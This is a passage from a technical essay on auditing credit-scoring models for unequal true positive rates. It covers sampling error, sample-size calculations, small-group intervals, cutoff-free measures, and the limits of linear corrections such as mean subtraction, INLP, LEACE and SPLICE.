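A rough calculation gives the difference in default rates that would produce this gap. His last model has an AUC of about 0.69, which corresponds to a separation of only 0.7 standard deviations in the worked example. With defaults weighted four to one, a 50% cutoff on the model's output amounts to a true default probability of about 20%. Under those assumptions, default rates of 23% for low earners and 18% for high earners would give TPRs of 73% and 57%, close to the full model's 72.8% and 56.0%. This doesn't establish that LendingClub's rates were 23% and 18%, but with a weak score, a five-point difference in base rates is enough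 to account for a gap of this size, even with no prejudice in the interest rates.

Boddupalli's own calibration curves also support the base-rate explanation. If underwriters had been too generous to high earners and the model had copied them, high earners would default more often than low earners with the same score, but the curves for the three income brackets nearly coincide. We would expect unequal base rates to produce this combination of near-equal calibration and unequal TPRs, although he presents it as calibration concealing an injustice.

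Unequal base rates do not explain every gap. In the last model, middle earners have a slightly higher TPR than low earners. If defaults become rarer as income rises, we would expect the opposite from default rates alone. Boddupalli's explanation, loan size, fits better here. Middle-income defaulters had borrowed a median of $16,000 and low-income defaulters $10,000. The model rates larger loans as riskier, so it catches a larger share of middle-income defaulters.

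Removing the inputs also did not help the lender find the defaulters it had been missing. Between the first model and the last, the TPR rose by 3 points for high earners and fell by 10 for low earners. About three quarters of the narrowing of the gap came from catching fewer low-income defaulters.

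## Measuring the gap when a group has few positive cases

Boddupalli could distinguish a gap of 2.6 points from zero because LendingClub's records contain more than 268,000 defaults. Most credit datasets contain far fewer. If the test set includes only a couple of dozen defaulters from a group, the measured TPR depends heavily on which ones they are, and two groups with the same underlying TPR can appear to be ten or twenty points apart.

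### The standard error of a true positive rate

Let t be the share of a group's positives that a classifier catches in the long run, and let n be the number of positives from that group in a random test set. Each of them counts as 1 if the classifier catches them and 0 if it misses them. A quantity of this kind has a variance of t(1 − t), and the average of n independent ones has a variance of t(1 − t)/n. The measured TPR is that average, so its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is

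SE = √(t(1 − t)/n).

Only positive cases count towards the sample size for a group's true positive rate (TPR), so an estimate from 50 defaulters is no more precise in a group of 10,000 borrowers than in a group of 100.

The two groups in a comparison consist of different people, so their errors are independent and their variances add up:

SE of the gap = √(t₁(1 − t₁)/n₁ + t₂(1 − t₂)/n₂).

About 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, and this distance is the margin of error. For the invented lender with 1,200 applicants, the measured gap was ten points whether repayment or default was the positive outcome. With repayment as the positive outcome, the gap is calculated from 900 repayers in one group and 170 in the other. Its margin of error is 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin grows to 19 points when default is the positive outcome, because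 the groups have only 100 and 30 defaulters, and the data are then compatible with no gap.

A 30% test split of German Credit leaves about 24 defaulters aged 25 or under and 66 older ones. If the true TPR for default is 70% in both groups, the standard error of the measured TPR is 9.4 points for the younger group and 5.6 for the older. The gap between them then has a standard error of 10.9 points and a 95% margin of about 21 points. The measured gap would exceed ten points roughly one time in three, even though the true gap is zero. Adding older defaulters would reduce this margin only slightly, because the 24 younger ones alone produce a margin of 18 points.

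Cross-validation uses the data better because it trains several models and tests each on data left out of its training, which gives a prediction for all 80 young and 220 older defaulters. The margin of error falls to about 12 points. Repeating this with more random splits doesn't reduce it much more, since every split reuses the same 80 people. These formulas also assume a cutoff fixed in advance, and choosing the cutoff from the same few cases adds error.

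### How many positives a comparison needs

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate how many positives would reveal a gap of a given size. The usual targets are a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With equal numbers of positives in the two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (t₁(1 − t₁) + t₂(1 − t₂)) / (t₁ − t₂)².

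The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm target and the 0.84 from the power target. Dividing n by the default rate gives the number of borrowers.

| True TPRs for default | Defaulters per group | Borrowers per group, 5% default | Borrowers per group, 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | about 1,800 | about 450 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 | about 7,060 | about 1,770 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,374 | about 27,470 | about 6,870 |

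Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample size. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, reach the same result by counting group members from the start. They divide the variance of a TPR, t(1 − t), by the base rate, so the variance is larger when the outcome is rarer. For a model that predicts income from US survey data, they found that auditing the TPR gap takes about 1.6 times as large a sample as comparing positive prediction rates. The difference is much larger when defaults are rare. At a 5% default rate, detecting a ten-point TPR gap takes 7,060 applicants per group, compared with about 290 to distinguish a 30% refusal rate from a 20% one.

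Singh and colleagues also show that a fixed sample should be divided between the groups in proportion to the square root of each group's variance. If one group has a 20% default rate and a 70% TPR, and the other has a 5% default rate and a 60% TPR, about 68% of the sample should come from the second group. The audit then needs about 8,120 borrowers in total, compared with 9,180 with an equal split.

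Someone auditing existing loans usually cannot choose the sample. With 24 defaulters in one group and 66 in the other, a standard test would detect a true gap between 70% and 60% only about 14% of the time. The true gap would have to be around 32 points for an 80% chance of detection. In a sample this small, a measured gap also has to exceed roughly 21 points to be statistically significant, so if the true gap is ten points, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the true gap.

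### Where the normal approximation fails

The margins above treat the measured TPR as normally distributed and use it in place of the unknown t. Both approximations fail when counts are small or the TPR is near 0% or 100%. If a model catches 22 of 24 defaulters, the formula gives a 95% interval from 81% to 103%. If it catches all 24, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that 24 defaulters are enough to determine the TPR exactly.

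Exact intervals avoid this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. They exclude only values of the true TPR that would make a result as extreme as the observed one very unlikely. The exact interval is 73% to 99% for 22 of 24, and 86% to 100% for 24 of 24.

The same failure can produce a false finding of unfairness. A model might catch 160 of 200 defaulters in a large group and all 5 in a small one. The small group adds nothing to the estimated standard error, so the 20-point gap appears to have a margin of error of under 6 points. But a model with a TPR of 80% in both groups would catch all five about a third of the time. An exact test shuffles the group labels among the 205 defaulters, and in about 33% of shuffles the small group again consists entirely of defaulters whom the model caught.

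Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose switching methods according to the counts. Their main measure is the difference in the share of people who receive a positive prediction, but they extend the method to equal opportunity. For a TPR gap the relevant counts are the caught and missed positives in each group. If all four are at least 30, the auditor uses the normal approximation, in the form of a Wald test. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation, which for a TPR gap amounts to this:

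1. Treat every TPR from 0% to 100% as equally plausible beforehand, in each group.
2. Update on the data. The plausible values for a group then follow a beta distribution with parameters (caught + 1) and (missed + 1).
3. Draw a TPR for each group from its distribution, subtract one from the other, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval, and report a gap only if the interval excludes zero.

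For the model that caught 5 of 5 positives in one group and 160 of 200 in the other, the interval runs from about −26 to +22 points. It includes zero, so it no longer shows a clear gap. The rule of 30 is hard to meet because it applies to misses as well. At a TPR of 70%, a group needs about 100 positives to have 30 misses, so the German test split is well within the range for the Bayesian method. Ferrara and colleagues tried other thresholds on census data. They found 1,159 violations across all groups and test splits when they used the Wald test wherever each count was at least one. Raising the minimum to 20 reduced the number to 1,097, and higher minimums barely changed it.

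The bootstrap, which many fairness toolkits offer, does not solve the problem. It draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the gap each time. If a model caught all five positives in a group, every resample of that group's positives contains only caught ones, so the bootstrap interval also shows no uncertainty in that group's true positive rate. One group in the census data had only two people in the test set. For the difference in positive predictions, the Wald and bootstrap intervals both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8.

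The Bayesian interval depends on the auditor's prior assumptions, which largely determine it when the group has only two people. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with priors based on the training data, the upper end of that interval dropped from 49 points to between 0 and 4. With 210 people in the group, the choice of prior made almost no difference. They also computed intervals for equal opportunity on census and reoffending data. These were wider than the intervals for positive predictions because equal opportunity is measured only on actual positives. Their German Credit results cover only positive predictions.

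### Coarse, undefined and exactly zero gaps

If each group has only one positive case, each TPR is either 0% or 100%, and the gap can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. To study such effects, Brzezinski and colleagues generated all 553,270,671 possible sets of eight counts for a dataset of 56 cases and calculated six fairness measures for each. As positives became scarcer, the TPR gap took fewer distinct values and was more often exactly zero. It was also more often undefined because one group had no positives.

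Counting the ways to distribute the positives among four cells (caught or missed, in either group) reproduces the pattern.

| Positives among 56 cases | Possible arrangements | Gap undefined | Gap exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4,495 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 680 | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 20% |

With two positives, six of the ten arrangements put both in the same group. Two of the other four give a gap of zero.

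These percentages assume that every arrangement is equally likely, so a classifier that misses all the positives counts as much as one that catches them all. Brzezinski and colleagues call this a strong assumption and defend it as a way to cover every case that might arise. They also acknowledge that a total of 56 may make undefined and zero results look more common than they are in larger datasets. The coarseness follows from arithmetic and does not depend on this assumption. How often a real classifier produces an exact zero depends on its TPR. For example, if it catches 5% of positives and each of the two groups has ten, there is a 36% chance that it misses all twenty and the measured gap is zero.

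The assumption that all arrangements are equally likely also affects the paper's conclusion that the mix of groups matters less to the TPR gap than the mix of outcomes. Under this assumption, a TPR based on 3 positives and a TPR based on 300 are both spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the analysis doesn't reflect the extra precision that 300 cases provide. In a real audit, a small group is hard to measure even if its outcomes are perfectly balanced.

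Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six kinds of classifier on Adult, a US census dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew subsets of 1,100 people, half of them women, and varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%. They repeated the training 50 times for each share, each time holding out a third of the people for testing. The gap in true positive rate between women and men became unstable when high earners were rare.

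Their figures for the overall TPR let us check the standard error formula. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The last column gives √(t(1 − t)/n), where t is the mean TPR and n is the approximate number of positives in the test set.

| High earners in subset | Positives in test set | Mean TPR | Standard deviation over 50 runs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
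| 50% | about 182 | 83.1% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | about 73 | 51.1% | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | about 36 | 30.0% | 7.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 5% | about 18 | 18.1% | 8.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 1% | about 4 | 2.9% | 9.6 points | 8.8 points |

The close match suggests that most of the instability came from the small number of test positives, and relatively little from differences between the trained models. The gap between two groups of equal size has twice the standard error of the overall TPR, because each group has half the positives and the two errors combine. With 10% high earners, the standard error of the gap would be about 15 points.

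Brzezinski and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy or positive prediction rates when outcomes are imbalanced, because those measures stay stable. But accuracy is stable largely because defaulters are too rare to affect it much. A model could identify most defaulters in one group and none in another and still have similar accuracy in both.

### Measures that need no cutoff

Another response is to compare the scores before applying a cutoff. In *Algorithmic Fairness on Imbalanced Datasets*, a 2025 conference paper, Yujia Chen and Raffaella Calabrese compare the two approaches on several public credit datasets, using common machine learning methods. According to the abstract, measures that depend on a cutoff often understate disparities under severe imbalance, while measures that cover the whole range of scores give more consistent results. They also propose a weighting that emphasises disparities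 when the outcome is rare. The conference listing among the University of Edinburgh Business School's past papers has only the abstract, which gives no effect sizes and doesn't name the datasets or the measures. No full paper seems to have appeared.

The TPR gap could plausibly understate the difference between groups. In the worked example with normal distributions, the gap shrank as default became rarer because the model stopped catching defaulters in either group. This results from where the cutoff lies, so more data would not change it. A lower cutoff or a cutoff-free measure could reveal the difference, but the precision of the comparison would still depend on the number of positives.

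The simplest alternative to the TPR gap that needs no cutoff is the difference between the two groups' average scores among actual positives. Elzayn and Goldin use it as one of their measures of imbalance. An average score keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards, such as whether a defaulter scored just below the cutoff or far below it. If positives' scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups and a slightly lower mean in one, then at a TPR of 70% the average score is as informative as the TPR would be with about 1.7 times as many positives. The 24 young defaulters in the German test split would then be as informative as about 42, still far short of 353.

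Comparing each group's AUC is more common, but a group's AUC ranks its positives only against its own negatives, so it does not change if the model lowers every score in the group by the same amount. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns against comparing AUCs as a fairness criterion because doing so leaves out how a group's positives rank against other groups' negatives. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes measuring this with the xAUC, the chance that a random positive from one group outranks a random negative from the other.

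In the worked example, when the model can infer the group, the AUC is 0.86 in both groups, although the TPRs are 57% and 24%. The xAUC, however, differs between the groups. A defaulter from the group with the 30% base rate outranks a repayer from the other group 96% of the time, while a defaulter from the 10% group outranks a repayer from the 30% group only 66% of the time.

ABROCA, a related measure that education researchers often use, is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the TPR against the FPR at every cutoff. It has the same weakness as the AUC, since the two curves in the worked example coincide and ABROCA is zero. Because an area cannot be negative, chance differences between the curves also raise ABROCA instead of cancelling out. In simulations of groups with identical true curves, *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found especially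 high values when one group and one outcome were both rare.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) therefore tested ABROCA against a distribution obtained by randomly reassigning people to groups. With balanced groups and outcomes and 1,000 test cases, the test reached 80% power only if the groups' true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. With a 90:10 split in the groups, the outcomes or both, power remained low even at 2,000 cases. When both splits are 90:10, a test set of 2,000 contains only about 20 positives from the smaller group, so ABROCA is limited by the same shortage of positives as the TPR gap.

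*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* proposes a cutoff-free fairness measure for credit. It compares how prediction errors, the distances between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, are distributed across groups. In simulations, unequal group sizes could reverse a comparison of the raw measure and make the fairer mechanism look worse, but a permutation test still distinguished fair from unfair mechanisms. On US mortgage data, the test rejected fairness for all four models tested. Atif and Giudici argue against using a cutoff because lenders set it partly according to their appetite for risk, so the result reflects the lending policy as well as the model. However, their measure cannot replace a comparison of TPRs, because it pools the errors for positives and negatives and mostly reflects the negatives when positives are rare.

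### Choosing what to report

Pooling several years of loans is the most direct remedy, because it adds actual positives. But a lender that sees 24 young defaulters a year would need almost 15 years to collect 353. Its customers, its products and the economy would change in that time, so the pooled TPR would not describe any particular year. The lender can apply today's model to old loans, as long as it did not train the model on them. It should also check whether the gap is similar from year to year before merging the figures. Merging small groups also adds cases, but the average can hide a low TPR in one of them.

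A group with few defaulters usually still has many repayers. For example, a group of 500 borrowers with a 5% default rate has 25 defaulters and 475 repayers. The 95% margin of error is 18 points for a default TPR of 70%, but under 3 points for a repayment TPR of 90%. An audit can therefore often establish whether a model wrongly refuses creditworthy people more often in one group, even if it can't precisely measure how often the model misses defaulters.

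An interval should accompany whichever measure the auditor chooses. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for distortions such as the missing outcomes of refused applicants. It also doesn't settle whether to presume a model fair or unfair when the data are inconclusive. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair. Both require the model to reach a minimum level of performance for every group, rather than equal performance across groups.

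Suppose the minimum TPR is 60% and the sample has 24 defaulters. Using an exact test at the 5% level, the optimist rejects the model only if it catches 9 or fewer of them, while the pessimist accepts it only if it catches 19 or more. For any result from 10 to 18 (a measured TPR of 42% to 75%), the verdict depends on the starting presumption. The optimist's rule also favours lenders with little data, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject a model. Under the pessimist's rule, a lender with a good model gains by collecting more data.

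Failing to find a gap between two groups' true positive rates (TPRs) does not establish parity. An auditor needs about 360 positive cases per group to show that the gap is smaller than ten percentage points, with 80% power when both true TPRs are 70%. Detecting a ten-point gap takes nearly the same number.

Some methods relax the standard for small groups. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even the largest possible disparity would pass. They consider this unjust because small groups are often the ones that fairness rules are meant to protect. The weighting also gives a lender an incentive to leave such groups out of its data.

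Testing more groups raises the risk of a false alarm, where an auditor finds a gap that doesn't exist. If an auditor tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level and the model is fair to all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Combining traits such as age, sex and ethnicity multiplies the number of groups. An auditor who tests them all needs a stricter threshold for each, and so needs more positive cases to detect the same gap.

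Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power zone". If a model gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, their test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them get negative predictions. The same arithmetic applies to TPRs. If a model catches only 10% of defaulters overall, a group with 20 defaulters cannot show a significantly lower TPR even if the model misses all 20. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the smallest detectable disparity for a given group size as a resolution limit.

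The auditor is then right to withhold a verdict, provided they publish the counts and the smallest gap the data could reliably reveal. For the German test split, they would report that with 24 young defaulters and 66 older ones, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 32 points or more.

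## What linear corrections can and cannot change

Once an auditor has established a TPR gap, the lender has to decide how to change the model. Many scorecards add up weighted features, and the obvious corrections keep that linear form. The lender can shift the features, delete one direction from them or restrict the weights. These corrections take little computation, but researchers have shown that they equalise the groups' average scores rather than their TPRs. When base rates differ, equalising the averages can create a TPR gap where a shared rule had none.

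### Three corrections, step by step

In mean subtraction, the lender subtracts from each applicant's features the averages for that applicant's group, then applies one linear model to the result. Every feature then averages zero in both groups, and so does every weighted sum of features. The lender has to know an applicant's group to do this, so it no longer uses a shared rule. With a fixed cutoff, the subtraction amounts to a group-specific intercept, which is equivalent to a separate cutoff for each group.

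Projection needs the group labels only while the lender builds the model. It removes from everyone's features the direction that reveals the group. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed doing this repeatedly, a method they call iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the features.
2. Treat its weights as a direction, and remove each person's component along that direction.
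3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the larger group.

The stopping rule is lax when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants and averages one standard deviation higher than the other group on some feature. Always guessing the larger group is right 95% of the time, and the best classifier using only that feature is about 0.01 percentage points more accurate. INLP could therefore stop without removing the difference, unless the lender weights the two groups equally in step 1.

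*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula. Let v be the difference between the two groups' mean features, Σ the covariance matrix of the features and x̄ their overall mean. For two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v].

The method subtracts a fraction of v from each person's features, and that fraction is the linear score that best predicts the group. Of all linear edits that equalise the group means, this one changes the features least. The paper also proves that linear models can predict the group no better than a constant if and only if the group means are equal. When they are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups. The paper calls this statistical parity, but it concerns only averages, so the shares of each group above a cutoff can still differ.

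The third correction leaves the features unchanged and restricts the weights w. The lender chooses the weights that predict best among those that satisfy a fairness condition. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) did this for support vector machines by adding fairness inequalities to the training problem. The simplest condition is w·v = 0, which again gives both groups the same average score. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that this kind of constraint is equivalent to a projection. The lender can solve the equation for one weight and substitute the result into the model, leaving an ordinary linear model with one fewer feature.

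None of these versions uses the actual outcome to define what is equalised. They are designed to treat the groups alike overall, and Ravfogel and colleagues state that their notion of fairness does not generally correspond to equal opportunity.

### When the group direction is the risk direction

Suppose that the groups differ only in their base rates, as in the earlier example with normal distributions. Defaulters have mean features μ₁ in both groups and repayers have μ₀ in both. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. A group with base rate π is a mixture of the two, so its mean is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, or μ₀ + πδ. The difference between the groups' means is therefore

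v = (π_A − π_B)δ.

The direction that reveals the group also separates defaulters from repayers. Linear erasure must send v to zero, which also sends δ to zero and gives defaulters and repayers the same mean features. In the normal example, where both classes also have the same spread, the erased features no longer distinguish them at all. Any model fitted to those features flags the same share of defaulters as of repayers, so its TPR gap is zero but it cannot predict default. The size of the difference in base rates hardly matters. With exactly known means, erasure would remove as much with base rates of 30% and 29% as with 30% and 10%, because it depends only on the direction of v.

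Subtracting each group's mean preserves the distance δ between its defaulters and repayers, but shifts groups with different base rates by different amounts. In a group with base rate π, defaulters then centre on (1 − π)δ and repayers on −πδ. With δ = 1.5, defaulters centre on 1.05 in the group with a 30% base rate and on 1.35 in the group with a 10% base rate. The table compares a cutoff of 0.9 on these shifted values with a shared cutoff of 1.2 on the original ones. If the groups are of equal size, the overall mean is 0.3, so the 1.2 cutoff is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.9 after subtracting the overall mean from every value.

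| Rule | TPR, 30% group | TPR, 10% group | FPR, 30% group | FPR, 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean subtracted | 62% | 62% | 12% | 12% |
| Each group's own mean subtracted | 56% | 67% | 9% | 15% |

The correction creates an 11-point gap between the groups' TPRs for default, which were equal under the shared rule. It also increases wrongful refusals in the group that repays more reliably. Refitting the model after the subtraction does not help. With a 50% probability cutoff, the refitted model identifies 35% of defaulters in one group and 47% in the other, compared with 43% in both under the shared rule.

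The same thing happens however the lender equalises the averages. Suppose a linear score has the same average m in both groups, and defaulters in each group score D higher on average than repayers. Defaulters in a group with base rate π then average m + (1 − π)D. If group A has the higher base rate, its defaulters score (π_A − π_B)D lower on average than group B's. The groups can therefore have equal average scores both overall and among defaulters only if their base rates match or D = 0.

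Real groups usually differ in other ways too, some of them unrelated to risk, and subtracting group means can then help. Suppose thinner credit files made both defaulters and repayers in the 10% group look one unit safer. The shared cutoff of 1.2 would catch 62% of defaulters in the 30% group and 24% in the 10% group. Subtracting group means removes this shift, and the rates become 56% and 67%, as before. The gap falls from 38 points to 11, and the 10% group now has the higher rate. The remaining gap would disappear if the base rates were equal.

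Projection also does less harm when the groups differ in a way unrelated to default. If the model has a second feature that does not help predict default but whose average differs between the groups by s, the group direction has a component of length 0.3 along the risk direction and a component of length s perpendicular to it.

| Irrelevant difference s | Angle between group and risk directions | Separation left after erasure | AUC |
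|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 45° | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 73° | 1.44 | 0.85 |

Before erasure, the separation was 1.5 and the AUC was 0.86. Linear erasure therefore reduces separation least when the groups differ mostly for reasons unrelated to default, and most when they differ only in how often they default. Even in the last row, defaulters' average scores differ between groups by 0.2 × 1.44, or about 0.29 standard deviations, so defaulters in the 10% group are more likely to be caught.

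### Correcting only among actual positives

A lender that wants equal TPRs can apply the same operations to actual positives alone. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) does this with principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few directions that retain most of their variation. The fair version first discards the direction in which the group means differ. For equal opportunity, the paper runs this procedure only on actual positives. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) likewise adapts its constraints to equal opportunity by conditioning on the positive label.

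The relevant direction is now u, the difference between the two groups' positives. If the groups differ only in base rates, u is zero, so the constraint w·u = 0 rules nothing out and the lender keeps the shared rule with its equal TPRs. If u is not zero, the correction removes only that difference. But if defaulters in one group differ from those in the other only in looking safer, u lies along δ, and removing it removes the signal again.

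The practical difficulty is estimating u, because the lender has to calculate it from the smallest cells in the data. Suppose there are k uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among the positives. The estimate of u then has a typical error of

√(k × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of positives in the training data. Each feature adds its own error, so the total grows with the square root of k. When the error is large, the lender projects out a direction that is mostly noise. The share of the true difference in average scores that it removes is roughly |u|² / (|u|² + error²).

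The table applies this to a true difference of half a standard deviation, with default as the positive outcome and 70% of each file used for training. The figure of 57 features comes from Kleindessner and colleagues' version of German Credit, which gives each category of a variable its own column.

| Data | Defaulters in training, by group | Features | Typical error | Share of true difference removed |
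|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by age | 56 and 154 | 57 | 1.18 | 15% |
| German Credit, by age | 56 and 154 | 5 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Taiwan cards, by sex | 2,016 and 2,639 | 22 | 0.14 | 93% |

In the training data, the gap in average scores is exactly zero in every row, so the failure appears only with new borrowers. Credit features are heavily correlated, which lowers their effective number, so the first row is probably too pessimistic. Making repayment the positive outcome would raise the first row's 15% only to about 22%, because there are just 77 young repayers in the training data. Means over all borrowers are more precise, but equalising them doesn't target true positive rates, which depend only on borrowers in the positive class.

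### Spread and shape

Even with a perfect estimate of u, the constraint applies only to average scores. *Fairness in Machine Learning* makes the problem easy to solve by replacing the count of missed positives with a linear function of the score. Two groups of defaulters can have the same average score but very different shares scoring above a cutoff.

Suppose defaulters' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A cutoff of 1 catches 69% of defaulters in the first group and 84% in the second. A cutoff of 2 catches 31% and 16%. The true positive rates match only at a cutoff of 1.5. The shape of the distributions also matters. If half of the first group's defaulters score 0.5 and half score 2.5, while all of the second group's score 1.5, a cutoff of 1 catches half of the defaulters in the first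 group and all of those in the second.

With several features, a lender can often tilt the decision boundary until the TPRs are equal at one chosen cutoff. This reduces accuracy, and the TPRs generally stop being equal when the lender moves the cutoff. Equal TPRs at every cutoff require the positives' scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that equal means are enough for this when both groups' features are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. Credit data, which includes counts of late payments and categories of employment, rarely meets these conditions.

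Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, show that when the spread of scores differs between groups, a linear model needs a separate intercept and a separate multiplier on the weights for each group. They standardise the score within each group, then give all groups the same average and standard deviation. They aim for equal predictions overall, so they do not condition on the outcome.

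Their results show that adjusting only the averages can leave most of the unfairness in place. They measure unfairness as the largest difference between groups, at any cutoff, in the share that falls below it. On intensive-care records, this difference was 15 points for an ordinary linear model, 14 after correcting only the intercept, and 3 after the full correction, with little change in prediction error. On data about crime in US communities, the full correction cut the difference from 61 points to 12, while the typical error rose from 0.15 to 0.19. Differences in spread are not always the problem, though. On law school grades, correcting only the intercept cut the difference from 43 points to 8, nearly as much as the full correction, which cut it to 7.

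A lender could rescale defaulters' scores in the same way, but it would have to estimate their standard deviation as well as their mean. With 56 young defaulters, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 9% of its value if scores are normal. Because the multiplier and intercept act on a single score, rescaling at any fixed cutoff is again equivalent to using a separate cutoff for each group.

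### The erasure experiments of 2020 and 2023

The best-known tests of linear erasure used text. In one, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad and compared the results for African American English and Standard American English. They kept the two dialects and the two moods equally common overall, and varied only how many of the happy tweets came from each dialect. This changes the gap in base rates and little else, so the experiment is unusually close to the derivation above.

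| Happy tweets in African American English | Difference in base rates | Accuracy before → after INLP | TPR gap before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 points |
| 70% | 40 points | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 points |
| 80% | 60 points | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 points |

The largest reduction in the gap came with the largest loss of accuracy. Some of that loss is acceptable, because with an 80% split a model can be right 80% of the time by guessing mood from dialect. But the first row shows that about 75% accuracy is possible when dialect carries no information about mood. A fall to 66% or 67% therefore suggests that INLP also removed information about mood, which is expected when the group and outcome directions converge.

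They also predicted the profession of people described in 393,423 online biographies, choosing among 28 professions. They measured the typical TPR gap between women and men across professions (the root mean square). With features from BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers, INLP reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 9.5, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 20.3 points to 12.4, and accuracy rose slightly. They used the refined version of INLP, which is closer to a correction among positives because each round trains the group classifier on members of one randomly chosen outcome class.

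*LEACE* repeated the biography test with BERT features and a single projection. The TPR gap between women and men fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, and accuracy fell by two points. Refitting the profession classifier to the erased features recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but raised the gap to 15.8, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The method guarantees that neither classifier's average scores differ between women and men, but the gap could still grow because the guarantee does not extend to the people within each profession. A scorecard that a lender fits after erasure is like the refitted classifier.

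Linear erasure also leaves information that a more flexible model can find. In a separate test on word vectors, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Many lenders use boosted trees, which are also nonlinear and may recover information that a linear model can't.

### Keeping the covariance with the outcome

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to prevent erasure from damaging the prediction task. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the smallest linear edit P that meets two conditions:

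- P sends the covariance between the features and the group to zero, as LEACE does.
- P leaves the covariance between the features and the outcome exactly as it was.

The theorem assumes that the covariance with the group and the covariance with default do not share a direction. This assumption fails if the groups differ only in base rates, because the first covariance is then a multiple of (π_A − π_B)δ and the second is a multiple of δ. The first condition then requires Pδ = 0 and the second requires Pδ = δ, so no edit can satisfy both unless δ is zero.

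If the two directions are merely close, a solution exists but distorts the features. After the method's rescaling, P can stretch some differences by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. At 10 degrees, the factor is nearly six, and the stretching also magnifies sampling noise. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the covariance can distort the features considerably.

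If a lender erases the group direction and then fits a logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every method that deletes the same direction provably gives the same predictions, because the deleted direction determines what information is lost. SPLICE and LEACE delete the same direction, so they are interchangeable in this case, which limits SPLICE's usefulness for scorecards. SPLICE can make a difference if the lender keeps the old weights or refits with a penalty.

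SPLICE did have an advantage in the experiments with a penalty. The researchers trained models to recognise professors' biographies and toxic comments on data where the outcome was increasingly correlated with gender or language, then tested them on data without that correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLICE kept higher accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the worst cell. The researchers measured accuracy rather than TPR gaps, and they say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

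### Newer constrained and kernel models

Some recent methods work when a lender has not recorded group membership. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from proxy features, subtract the part of every feature that those probabilities predict, and fit the model to what remains. For continuous outcomes, they cap the share of variation in the predictions that the group explains. For yes-or-no outcomes, they penalize a logistic regression when its predicted probabilities depend on the estimated group. Like mean subtraction, these methods aim for equality between groups overall.

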